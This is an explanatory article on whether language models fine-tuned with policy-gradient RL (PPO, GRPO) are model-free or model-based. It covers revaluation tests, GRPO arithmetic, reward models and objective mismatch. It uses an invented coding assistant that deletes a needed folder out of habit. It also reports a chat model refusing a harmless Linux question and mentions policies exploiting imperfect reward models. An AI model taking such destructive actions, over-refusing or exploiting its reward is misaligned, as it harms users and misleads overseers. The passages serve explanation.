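# Whether language models fine-tuned by policy-gradient reinforcement learning are model-free or model-based

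## What the two labels mean and how language models are trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, without being shown the right answer. After it acts, it receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and it shifts towards whatever scored well. Researchers divide reinforcement learning methods into two families. Model-based methods use a model of the environment, which predicts what would follow an action. Model-free methods improve by trial and error without such a model. The division comes from work on mazes, board games and robots, where the learner usually began with no knowledge of its surroundings.

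Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to classify in this scheme. Their developers use reinforcement learning late in training, mostly with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which are both model-free methods. But by then the network has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, and in doing so has probably learned a good deal about what tends to follow what. So one can call the finished system model-free because of how it was trained, or model-based because of what the network has learned. People who argue about the safety of these systems have a reason to care which label fits, since foresight seems to belong with model-based systems and habit with model-free ones.

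### States, actions and policies

The formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The move from the old state to the new one is a transition. Chance may play a part in it, so a probability distribution describes how the environment behaves:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

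A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim of training is to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. A value is an estimate of the total reward from a given state or action onward. A state can have a high value even if it yields no reward itself, such as an empty corridor that leads to food.

An environment model is anything that predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward, that would follow an action. Examples include the rules of chess, a physics simulator, and a neural network fitted to recordings of a robot arm. A model can generate sample outcomes without listing every possible outcome and its probability. For example, a program that simulates rolling twelve dice and returns the total is a model of the total, even if nobody has calculated the probability of any particular sum.

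One use of such a model is planning, in which the learner predicts the consequences of several candidate actions, evaluates them, and chooses an action based on the result. A learner can have a model without using it to plan.

These terms can be applied to language models in more than one way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the policy is the network itself. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, when a single score arrives. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the whole response as one action and says that the standard setup has no state transitions, because the response does not determine the next prompt. In Poupart's university lecture *Model-Based RL and RL from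 Human Feedback* (2026), the environment is the user and the state is the conversation so far.

The choice of description changes what an environment model would have to know.

| Description | State | Action | What an environment model would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token (Yang and colleagues) | Prompt and text so far | Next token | The same text with one token added |
| Whole response (Lambert) | Prompt | Complete response | At most the score, since no next state exists |
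| Conversation (Poupart) | Past utterances | The system's next utterance | The user's reply |

In the token-by-token description, the transition is trivial to predict, because appending a token to a text always gives the text with that token appended. The only randomness is in the network's choice of tokens. Predicting a user's reply, or what a program will print when a network runs it, is a different sort of problem. So we can't say whether a network has an environment model without specifying which environment we mean.

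### Model-free and model-based methods

In the textbook definition, model-based methods solve the problem with an environment model and planning, while model-free methods learn by trial and error. Poupart makes the same distinction but adds that model-free methods have no *explicit* transition or reward model. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two by how they use data. A model-based method fits a model of the dynamics to the learner's experience and then improves the policy on simulated experience, while a model-free method updates the policy or the value estimates directly from the learner's experience.

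All of these definitions classify a method by whether someone built a predictive component into it, or let it learn one, and used that component. They don't restrict what happens inside the policy. On the textbook account, a policy may be a simple lookup table or involve as much computation as a search.

Engineers use environment models in two main ways, both described in Stanford's lecture slides *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One is to plan just before acting. The system samples many action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and acts on the best sequence. Because the model may be wrong, the system can carry out only the beginning of the plan and then plan again. The slides describe a five-fingered robot hand that was controlled this way, using three small neural networks as its environment model. The engineers alternated between collecting about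 30 attempts with the planner and updating the model, and the physical hand learned to rotate two Baoding balls in its palm in about four hours.

The other use is to generate simulated experience for training the policy, which can afterwards act without using the model. Many textbooks also count this as planning ("background planning"), but the narrower sense above, where predictions are used to choose an action on the spot, is the one that matters for what a network does when it acts. Dyna, a classic design of this type, applies the same update rule to real and simulated steps. In a maze with 47 positions, a learner using only real steps took about 25 runs to get close to the best route, while one with 50 simulated steps for every real step took about three.

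That experiment used the same update rule throughout and changed only the source of the experience, so the two families differ less than their names suggest. Poupart points out that learning from model-generated samples closely resembles a common model-free technique, the replay buffer, in which the learner stores real experience and trains on it again. Unlike a replay buffer, a model can also produce samples for actions the learner has never tried, which helps if those samples are accurate and hurts if they aren't. In another maze experiment, a shortcut opened after the Dyna learner had settled on a longer route. The learner never found it, because its model contained no shortcut and more planning made it less likely to explore.

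### The revaluation test

An observer can tell the two kinds of decision apart from the outside. Suppose an animal has learned that the left door of a maze leads to cheese and the right door to water. For each door it has a cached value, which is a stored estimate built up over many visits. The value is 10 for the left door and 4 for the right, and the animal always takes the door with the higher value, so it goes left. Then, outside the maze, it learns that cheese now makes it ill, so cheese is now worth 0 to it.

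An animal that plans with an environment model switches to going right on its first trip back. It predicts that left leads to cheese, which is now worth 0, and chooses right because water is worth 4.

An animal that relies on cached values has no such route from the news to the door. The number 10 is attached to the door, and nothing records that the 10 came from cheese. The number changes only when the animal goes through the door again, by the rule

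$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the cached value, $r$ the reward just received and $\alpha$ the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 0$, every visit takes away a fifth of what is left. The value runs from 10 to 8, then 6.4, 5.12, 4.096 and 3.277. After four disappointing visits the left door is still ahead, by less than a tenth of a point. Only after the fifth does the animal turn right. A higher learning rate shortens the delay (at 0.5 it takes two visits) but no learning rate gets it down to zero.

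I will call this the revaluation test. The experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, away from the place where the learner acts, and then checks whether the learner's first choice back there reflects the change. McGill's *Model-Based RL* (2026), another set of lecture slides, makes the more general point that when one part of a problem changes, other parts stay the same. When the cheese goes bad, the map of the maze is still correct, so a planner can keep the map and change only the value of the cheese.

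In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran the test on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused to eat any pellets. The next day they put the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had been ill pressed it significantly less than the others from the start, though pressing it had never made them ill. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad.

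A year later Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less after the pellets lost their appeal, while rats that had made 500 hardly changed. The second group may still have known what the lever led to and pressed it out of habit, so the experiment doesn't establish that they had lost this knowledge.

Two cautions apply when using the test on artificial systems. A Dyna-style learner could choose from cached values alone and still pass, if its model stored "left leads to cheese" separately from "cheese is worth 10" and it had time to rehearse before choosing. Five imagined visits lower the left door's value to 3.277, just as five real ones do. Passing therefore suggests that the learner used a model at some point between finding out that the cheese had gone bad and choosing a door, but not necessarily while choosing. With a language model, the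 natural way to tell it that the cheese has gone bad is to write it in the prompt, which makes the information part of the state. A network that had seen many similar warnings in training could then respond correctly without working out any consequences.

### The training sequence

A language model goes through several stages of training, and reinforcement learning comes late. It starts with next-token pretraining. The network reads a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make each actual token $x_t$ as probable as possible given the tokens before it:

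$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The result is the pretrained network, which many papers call the base model. It continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency through supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and train the network to reproduce the responses, using the same objective as in pretraining on a much smaller, more carefully selected set of text.

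Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model now writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. A policy-gradient method such as PPO makes the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to how much better than expected the response scored. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference copy of the network:

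$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

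Despite its name, a reward model is not an environment model in the sense used above, because it scores a finished response and does not predict a next state. Poupart's looser definition of model-based learning requires a transition "and/or" a reward model, so someone could argue that RLHF is partly model-based.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a check on the result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, made the approach famous. By then the training stages no longer came in a fixed order. According to Lambert, R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning again on about 800,000 samples, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. In 2026, several developers use reinforcement learning to train a number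 of specialist networks separately, then train a single final network to match them. Kimi K3, for example, uses nine specialist networks.

Lambert, comparing RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, notes that the policy ordinarily starts from random numbers, whereas a language model's policy starts from a pretrained network. This is the most important point in this history for the two labels. The fact that a method does not learn an environment model suggests that a randomly initialized learner begins without one, but not that a pretrained learner does.

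### Three questions in place of one

"Is it model-free or model-based?" therefore runs together several things that can vary separately:

1. Does the training algorithm use an environment model?
2. Does the network contain one?
3. Does the network plan with it when it acts?

In the older examples the answers often agree, which is probably why one label seemed enough. All three answers are no for the animal that has only cached door values, and all three are yes for the robot hand if the whole system counts as the network. But the answers can easily differ. For example, a simple reactive policy can be trained on simulated experience and then deployed without the simulator. The training algorithm is model-based, but the deployed policy has no model and does no planning.

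Another example, an invented one, is a coding assistant trained only on real attempts and their test results. When asked what a certain delete command does, it correctly explains that the command would wipe a folder the user needs. In the middle of a task it issues the command anyway, because in training that command usually preceded a passed test. The assistant had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it to choose, which is also one reading of how Adams's overtrained rats behaved. If the assistant instead predicted the loss of the folder and picked another command for that reason, it would be planning, even though the training algorithm was the same. Some networks trained by model-free methods do seem to plan internally.

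| System | Training uses an environment model | System contains one | Plans with it when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with cached door values only | No | No | No |
| Robot hand with a planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reactive policy, trained in a simulator and deployed without it | Yes | No | No |
| Coding assistant that deletes from habit | No | Yes | No |
| Coding assistant that foresees the loss and avoids it | No | Yes | Yes |

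The questions also call for different evidence. Reading the training code is enough to tell whether the algorithm uses an environment model. Finding out whether the network contains one requires testing what it can predict, and about which environment. Whether the network plans is harder to establish than either, because it can predict correctly and act sensibly without the prediction having caused the action. The direct test is to change the prediction and see whether the action changes too.

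## Why the training algorithm counts as model-free

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, and neither contains a component that predicts the next state. On that basis, Yang and colleagues class nearly all reinforcement learning on language models as model-free. This is right for the update rule but less certain for a whole training run, where the answer depends on what counts as the environment.

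### The policy gradient

The quantity that training tries to raise is $J(\theta)$, the average total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over rollouts from the current policy, which the training code estimates by averaging over a sample of them. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make the action taken, $a_t$, more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the outcome was after that action. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no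 effect.

Supervised fine-tuning uses almost the same update as policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In Poupart's comparison, both follow $\nabla \log \pi$, but supervised fine-tuning applies it to a good response that someone else supplied, always with weight 1, while reinforcement learning applies it to the network's own output with a weight that depends on the reward. A policy-gradient step therefore resembles training the network to imitate its own past behaviour, with failures counted negatively.

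The formula contains no transition probabilities, which is odd at first sight, since the reward obviously depends on how the environment responds. They drop out in the derivation. The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and this does include the environment's part, $p$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then removes every term without $\theta$ in it, and the environment doesn't depend on the network's parameters. What remains is

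$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The environment still determines which rollouts occur and how well they score, but learning requires only samples from it, not $p$ itself. This is the mathematical reason for calling the method model-free.

### How REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO differ

REINFORCE, the oldest of the three, weights each action by the total reward that followed it. This is correct on average but very noisy. If every response to some prompt scores between 7 and 9, REINFORCE pushes up the probabilities of all of them, and the policy improves only because it pushes some up slightly more than others.

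PPO reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward that followed each state. The baseline is an estimate of the state's value from a second network, the critic, and the difference is called the advantage. PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data.

GRPO keeps the limit and drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because usually only the last token of a response receives a score, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

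$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Each token then contributes one term to the objective:

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each response and then over the group. $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, and $\rho$ is the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO uses this ratio because the network changes while the batch stays the same. Weighting by the ratio approximates an update on rollouts from the current policy, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains.

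The clip function limits how far a token's probability moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token from a good response becomes 1.2 times as likely as it was when the response was sampled, the clipped term is constant and no longer pushes the probability up. For a token from a bad response, the downward push stops at 0.8 times. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was still identical to the one that generated the responses, and clipping had no effect.

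| Method | Weight on each token | Extra network |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Total reward that followed | None |
| PPO | Reward that followed, minus the critic's estimate | Critic |
| GRPO | Response's reward relative to its group | None |

PPO's critic predicts only how much reward to expect from the current state onward. Because it makes predictions, it is the most likely candidate for an environment model, but its output is the same kind of quantity as the cached value on the maze door and doesn't show what the next state will be.

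### One GRPO step

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the network writes four responses, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 308. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer, 408, and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this reward scheme.

Their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation is

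$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} = 0.433$$

So the correct response has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. (Software that divides by 3 instead of 4 inside the square root gets a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

Every token in the correct response now gets the weight 1.73. For a token that had a probability of 0.2, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its raw score (the network's output before conversion to a probability) is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The weighted gradient for that score is therefore $1.73 \times 0.8 = 1.39$, before averaging over tokens and responses. For a token with the same probability in a wrong response, it is $-0.58 \times 0.8 = -0.46$. GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, whether or not the token was useful, so even a mistake that the correct response later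 fixed gets 1.73.

The rarer a correct response is, the more strongly the update reinforces it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, so a single correct response would have an advantage of 7.94, and each of the others would have −0.13. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

This step requires the four texts, their rewards, and the probabilities that the old, current and reference versions of the network assign to the tokens in those texts. It compares the four responses that were generated, without working out what would have happened if the second response had multiplied 17 by 20 first and then by 4. Someone could save the texts and rewards to a file, shut down the answer checker, and compute the same update a week later.

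### Dyna, Dreamer and AlphaZero

Poupart's lecture contains pseudocode for both GRPO and Dyna, a design that mixes real and simulated steps. After each real step, the Dyna code compares the next state that its model predicted, $T(s,a)$, with the state $s'$ that followed, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It then picks some states and actions arbitrarily, uses $T$ to predict what would follow, and updates its value estimates as if those steps had occurred. The GRPO code has no $T$ and never compares a predicted state with an actual one.

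Dreamer, a family of systems that learn control from images, relies on its model more heavily. It compresses its observations into an internal state, learns to predict the next internal state and the reward, and trains its policy on short sequences generated by the model, typically about 15 steps long. It uses a learned value estimate to account for rewards beyond that point. When Dreamer acts, it uses part of the model to track the current state, but the policy picks an action without looking ahead.

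AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, doesn't learn its model, because its programmers gave it the rules of each game. Before each move, it uses the rules to generate the positions that could follow and explores the promising ones in a search tree. During training, its neural network learns to match the moves that the search selects and to predict who will win. AlphaZero therefore uses its model both in training and in play.

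Whether a language model's fine-tuning is model-free depends on where its rollouts come from as well as on the update rule. Poupart lists "a few steps of policy gradient" as one way to plan with a learned model. If the rollouts come from a learned simulator, the same formula that made GRPO model-free is part of a model-based method.

### Text generation as a perfect simulation

For a single response to a prompt, the rollouts come from a process whose rules the training code contains in full. In the token-by-token description, the only rule is to append the chosen token:

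$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this transition function degenerate because it gives probability one to the current text with the new token appended, and zero to everything else. A program that appends tokens therefore computes the next state exactly, whereas a robot simulator only approximates physical effects such as friction.

One can argue that GRPO is model-based because its training code is given a model of the environment and uses it to generate data. AlphaZero was also given its model, and it counts as model-based. On this view, each rollout is a perfectly accurate simulation.

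Researchers don't usually call an algorithm model-based just because it has access to a simulator. DQN, a standard example of a model-free method, learned Atari games on an emulator, a program that computes the next screen exactly. It counts as model-free because it only played the games and never used the emulator to compare the results of possible moves before choosing one. GRPO likewise only samples from its environment.

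The reply works, but GRPO exploits the simulator more than DQN did. It starts four or 64 responses from exactly the same state, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do. Yang and colleagues say that methods without a critic have done so well on language models partly because the environment is "fully resettable", so developers can replace a learned baseline with more samples. VinePPO, a variant they describe, also returns to intermediate points in a response by feeding the partial text back in. It writes several continuations from each point and uses their average reward as the value of that point. Other methods come closer to AlphaZero by branching at tokens where the network was uncertain and building a tree of partial responses, though there is no sharp line between any of these methods and the next.

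Treating the whole response as one action eliminates the transitions. *REBEL* (2024) does this because the transitions are deterministic, and treats each possible response as one arm, or available action, of a bandit problem. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states more generally that if actions don't affect the next state, reinforcement learning reduces to a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, with no next state to predict.

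Under either description, the label "model-free" is not very informative about single-turn text generation. It normally implies that the learner must act without knowing how its environment behaves, but here that behaviour is either trivial or absent. The uncertainty is in how the network itself will continue the text and how the result will score.

### The reward model as a partial environment model

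The case for calling the training model-based is stronger for RLHF, because a learned network supplies the score. RLHF would count as model-based under Poupart's looser definition, though Poupart covers RLHF in the same lecture and never calls it model-based.

The bandit description strengthens the argument. If the environment is a person who reads a response and judges it, the judgement is all that the environment returns, so a network that predicts the judgement models the whole environment. The policy generates thousands of responses that no person reads and learns from the predicted judgements, which looks a lot like Dyna without the steps in the real environment.

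But what the reward model learns to predict is not quite a reward. As *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) sets out the problem, the true reward is unobservable, and developers see only which of two responses a person preferred. The standard assumption relates the two by

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } \tilde a) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,\tilde a)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

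If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, people prefer the first 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level. In Dyna, the learner eventually takes the real step and observes its reward, but RLHF has no such reward to observe. Developers can collect more comparisons, but during reinforcement learning the reward model's output is the reward.

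The first GRPO run was closer to the Dyna pattern than most RLHF is. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the responses were scored by a learned reward model trained on rule-based judgements of correctness, so it was predicting something a program could check. The paper also describes an iterative version, which retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses mixed with 10% of older data. The engineers of the robot hand similarly alternated between collecting attempts and updating their environment model. But *DeepSeekMath's* reward model predicted only scores and never a next state, so it was at most a partial environment model.

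Research on model-based learning has turned out to be useful for RLHF in any case. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a weakness in how people train environment models. The model learns to make the observed next states as probable as possible,

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

while the planner that uses it tries to get as much reward as possible. Developers assume that progress on the first objective brings progress on the second. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between them objective mismatch.

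They trained 1,000 environment models for cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. The models' accuracy on data from across the whole range of states had no clear relation to how much reward the planner earned with them. The relation was stronger, though still loose, for accuracy on data from expert runs.

They then searched for small changes to the last layer of a good cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without making the model's predictions fit the data less well. The reward fell from 176 to 98, measured over five trials, while the accuracy rose slightly. A small error at a crucial moment had ruined the plan, and the average accuracy didn't reveal it. This was a deliberate attack on a simple task, so it shows that such models exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary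 training produces them.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, applied the idea to RLHF. The reward model takes the place of the environment model. Developers train it to agree with human comparisons, then use a policy-gradient method to optimize the language model for responses that the reward model scores highly. The paper adds a third part, the evaluations that developers use to judge the finished system, so one measure can improve without another at any of the three links between these parts. Reward models typically agree with at most 60–75% of held-out human judgements, so a response can score well even if people dislike it. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra attribute such refusals, along with wordiness and excessive hedging, to reward models that score unhelpful phrases too highly.

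They also say the comparison is limited, because many remedies from model-based research assume a true reward from the environment against which to check the model, and RLHF has none. Another difference is that errors in an environment model accumulate. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a model trained to predict one step can be badly wrong after many, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A reward model scores a finished response once, so its errors can't accumulate this way.

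Like model-based learning, RLHF optimises a policy against a learned predictor, so the policy may learn behaviour for which the predictions are too favourable. PPO is correctly called model-free, but it still carries this risk.

### Tools, websites and other computers

Many language models now work through tools. In van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues' textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agentic language model is a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, passes its commands to tools and feeds back the results. With a tool in the loop, the next state contains text that the network didn't write:

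$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, z_t), \qquad z_t \sim p(z \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a complete command, such as a search query, and $z_t$ is the response. Nobody can write down the distribution $p$ for the open web.

Developers use the same algorithm anyway. *DeepDiver* (2025) trained a network to search the open web with GRPO, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) starts from the same formula for mathematical reasoning with tools. This works because, as the derivation showed, the website's probabilities don't depend on the network's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. The formula has factors for the query's tokens but none for the results page's tokens, so GRPO does not train the network to predict the page.

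A made-up example shows the drawback of this. Suppose four rollouts send the same sensible query, and the website is down for three of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the responses are equally long, the pushes on the query's tokens cancel, because $1.73 - 3 \times 0.58$ is zero up to rounding. If only one of the four had sent the sensible query and run into the outage, while another had guessed the answer correctly, the step would have made the sensible query less likely. The luck averages out over many groups, but this takes more rollouts. A learner with a model of the website could have attributed the failure to the outage.

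The case for calling the training model-free is strongest here, because the environment is complicated, it matters, and the algorithm has no representation of it. But if developers replaced the live web with a second network that writes plausible search results, GRPO would run unchanged on simulated experience, and the training would be model-based by the standard we apply to Dreamer.

### How much depends on the boundary

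In textbook reinforcement learning, the boundary between learner and environment is usually obvious. For language models, people draw it in several places, and whether a fine-tuned model counts as model-free or model-based depends on where they draw it.

| What counts as the environment | What it returns | Does training use a model of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | The text plus one token | The exact rule is in the code, but GRPO only samples from it |
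| A person judging responses | A preference | Yes in RLHF, though it predicts no next state |
| An answer checker | Pass or fail | No, training uses the checker itself |
| Tools and websites | New text | No, unless developers train on an imitation |

The boundary between system and environment also affects how we describe the system in use. A coding assistant might run its program on a test copy of a database before running it on the real one. The test run is just another action if we count the test copy as part of the environment. But if we count the copy and the rest of the harness as part of the system, then the system has consulted a model of its environment before acting, which is planning. Both descriptions are compatible with ordinary GRPO training.

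The update rule is the same in every row. PPO and GRPO adjust a policy from sampled outcomes, and neither learns nor uses a predictor of next states. One can dispute this only by looking beyond the update to what surrounds it, such as the reward model or the source of the rollouts. Yang and colleagues do this when they suggest that pretraining may already have built the environment model.

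## Whether the pretrained network is the missing environment model

Dreamer learns to predict its environment and then trains a policy on the predictions. Similarly, a language model first learns to predict text, and then a policy-gradient method trains it to write text that scores well. If learning to predict text counts as learning an environment model, the whole pipeline looks a lot like Dreamer, and it seems model-free only if you look at the second stage alone.

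Yang and colleagues class PPO and GRPO as model-free, but they call it "an interesting perspective" that the pretrained network is an implicit model of the dynamics of language. On this view, pretraining "builds the world model and RL optimizes a policy on top of it". They phrase the passage conditionally and draw no conclusions from it.

Some participants in online debates about AI safety are more definite. One says that OpenAI had a model-free era, when it trained small networks with PPO, and then moved to model-based reinforcement learning with Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). But this participant makes the claim in passing, in an argument about the history of PPO, and doesn't define "model-based". *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes further than Yang and colleagues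 by treating one pretrained network as the policy, the reward function and the transition function at the same time.

The argument works only if the network predicts how an environment responds, not just what people write, and if those predictions hold for actions the system itself takes. Fine-tuning also has to use the predictions, as Dreamer does. Otherwise, the network is just a good starting point for training.

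### What a next-token predictor predicts

According to Yang and colleagues, pretraining teaches the network to predict $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the notation for a policy. An environment model would be $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. In the token-by-token description, learning which token comes next means learning which action the writer took.

Xu and colleagues point out that the pretraining loss is the same as the loss in behavioural cloning, where a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert. On this reading, pretraining produces an imitation of human writers, and reinforcement learning then improves on it. A robot can be trained the same way, by first imitating a human operator and then practising with PPO, and hardly anyone would call it model-based because of the imitation.

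This objection is too quick, though, because people write down what happened to them as well as what they did. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, considers a text that records a goal $g$ and then alternates between observations $o$ and actions $a$. If $h_t$ is the record so far, the probability of the next action and its result is

$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

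The factor $\pi$ is a policy and the factor $p$ is an environment model. Next-token prediction trains both with the same loss and parameters. For example, in a recorded session on a Linux computer where someone types `ls` and the computer prints a list of files, the network learns to predict both the person's command and the computer's output.

The order of the text also affects what the network learns. Zhu notes that if the later observation comes before the action, the network learns to infer the action from its result. Much ordinary prose has this order. For example, "The bridge reopened after engineers replaced two cables" trains the network to guess the repair from the reopening, which is less useful for deciding whether to replace the cables.

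The objection that the network models only people is much weaker for conversation, where the environment is a person. Levine argues in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that a reinforcement learning method could in principle use a language model's knowledge of human behaviour to optimise for what users do later. A network that predicts how people reply has an environment model under Poupart's description of a conversation.

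Pretraining can produce models of whatever environments have their responses written out in the training text. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A pretrained network easily meets that definition, but meeting it doesn't establish how accurate the network's predictions are.

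### Predicting the results of the system's own actions

Text records what happened when particular people acted, but often leaves out their reasons. Suppose the training text contains 100 sessions in which someone runs a disk-repair command. In 90 of them, the person had first disconnected the disk from the running system without mentioning it, and the repair worked. In the other ten, the person left the disk connected and lost files.

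A network trained on these sessions should predict a 90% chance of success after the command, which is correct for sessions of this kind. But if a coding assistant built on the network runs the command and never disconnects the disk, it will lose files every time. The prediction is useless for the assistant because the assistant chooses its actions differently from the people in the sessions.

Zhu warns that predicting plausible sequences doesn't imply accurately predicting what an action will cause. Ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Reinforcement learning makes this problem more pressing because it is meant to change which actions the network takes, and the new actions may lead to situations that the pretraining text rarely covers.

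A pretrained network can still be used as an environment model if it is prompted to predict the result of an action. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), a language model receives the current observation and an action, and predicts the next observation from what it learned in pretraining. In another version, the prompt also contains five randomly chosen examples of real transitions. Both versions serve as baselines for networks fine-tuned on recorded transitions or supplied with retrieved ones. The comparison also includes an oracle that always predicts correctly. Nobody could build one in practice, but it shows how well the agent could do with a flawless model.

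The setup also includes an agent that picks an action directly from the current observation, without simulating anything. *How To Train Your World Model* calls this the "model-free baseline". As in the textbook definitions, a system isn't model-based just because its parameters contain the relevant knowledge.

### Whether fine-tuning uses the predictions

Xu and colleagues say outright that a pretrained network is an environment simulator, by which they mean that it can generate a rollout for any prompt. Their wording seems to offer the strongest support for the model-based reading, but their transition function only appends the chosen token to the text, so it contains nothing learned. Their reward for a token is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the network gives it. Everything learned in this scheme is one distribution over next tokens, which they use in several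 roles.

*VLA-RFT* (2025) trains robots with GRPO and uses a second network as the environment model. The policy takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. During fine-tuning, the second network, trained beforehand on recorded data, predicts the trajectory those movements would produce. GRPO then updates the policy using a reward that depends on the predicted trajectory, so the training is model-based in the same way as Dreamer's.

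A wrong prediction affects training differently in the two cases. Suppose the second network wrongly predicts that a loose grip will lift a heavy cup. The reward for a loose grip is then too high, and GRPO trains the robot to hold cups loosely. Now suppose a pretrained language model wrongly predicts what some Python function returns. The error affects which programs the model generates but not how they are scored, because in outcome-based training the test suite runs the actual function. Programs that rely on the error fail, and GRPO makes them less likely.

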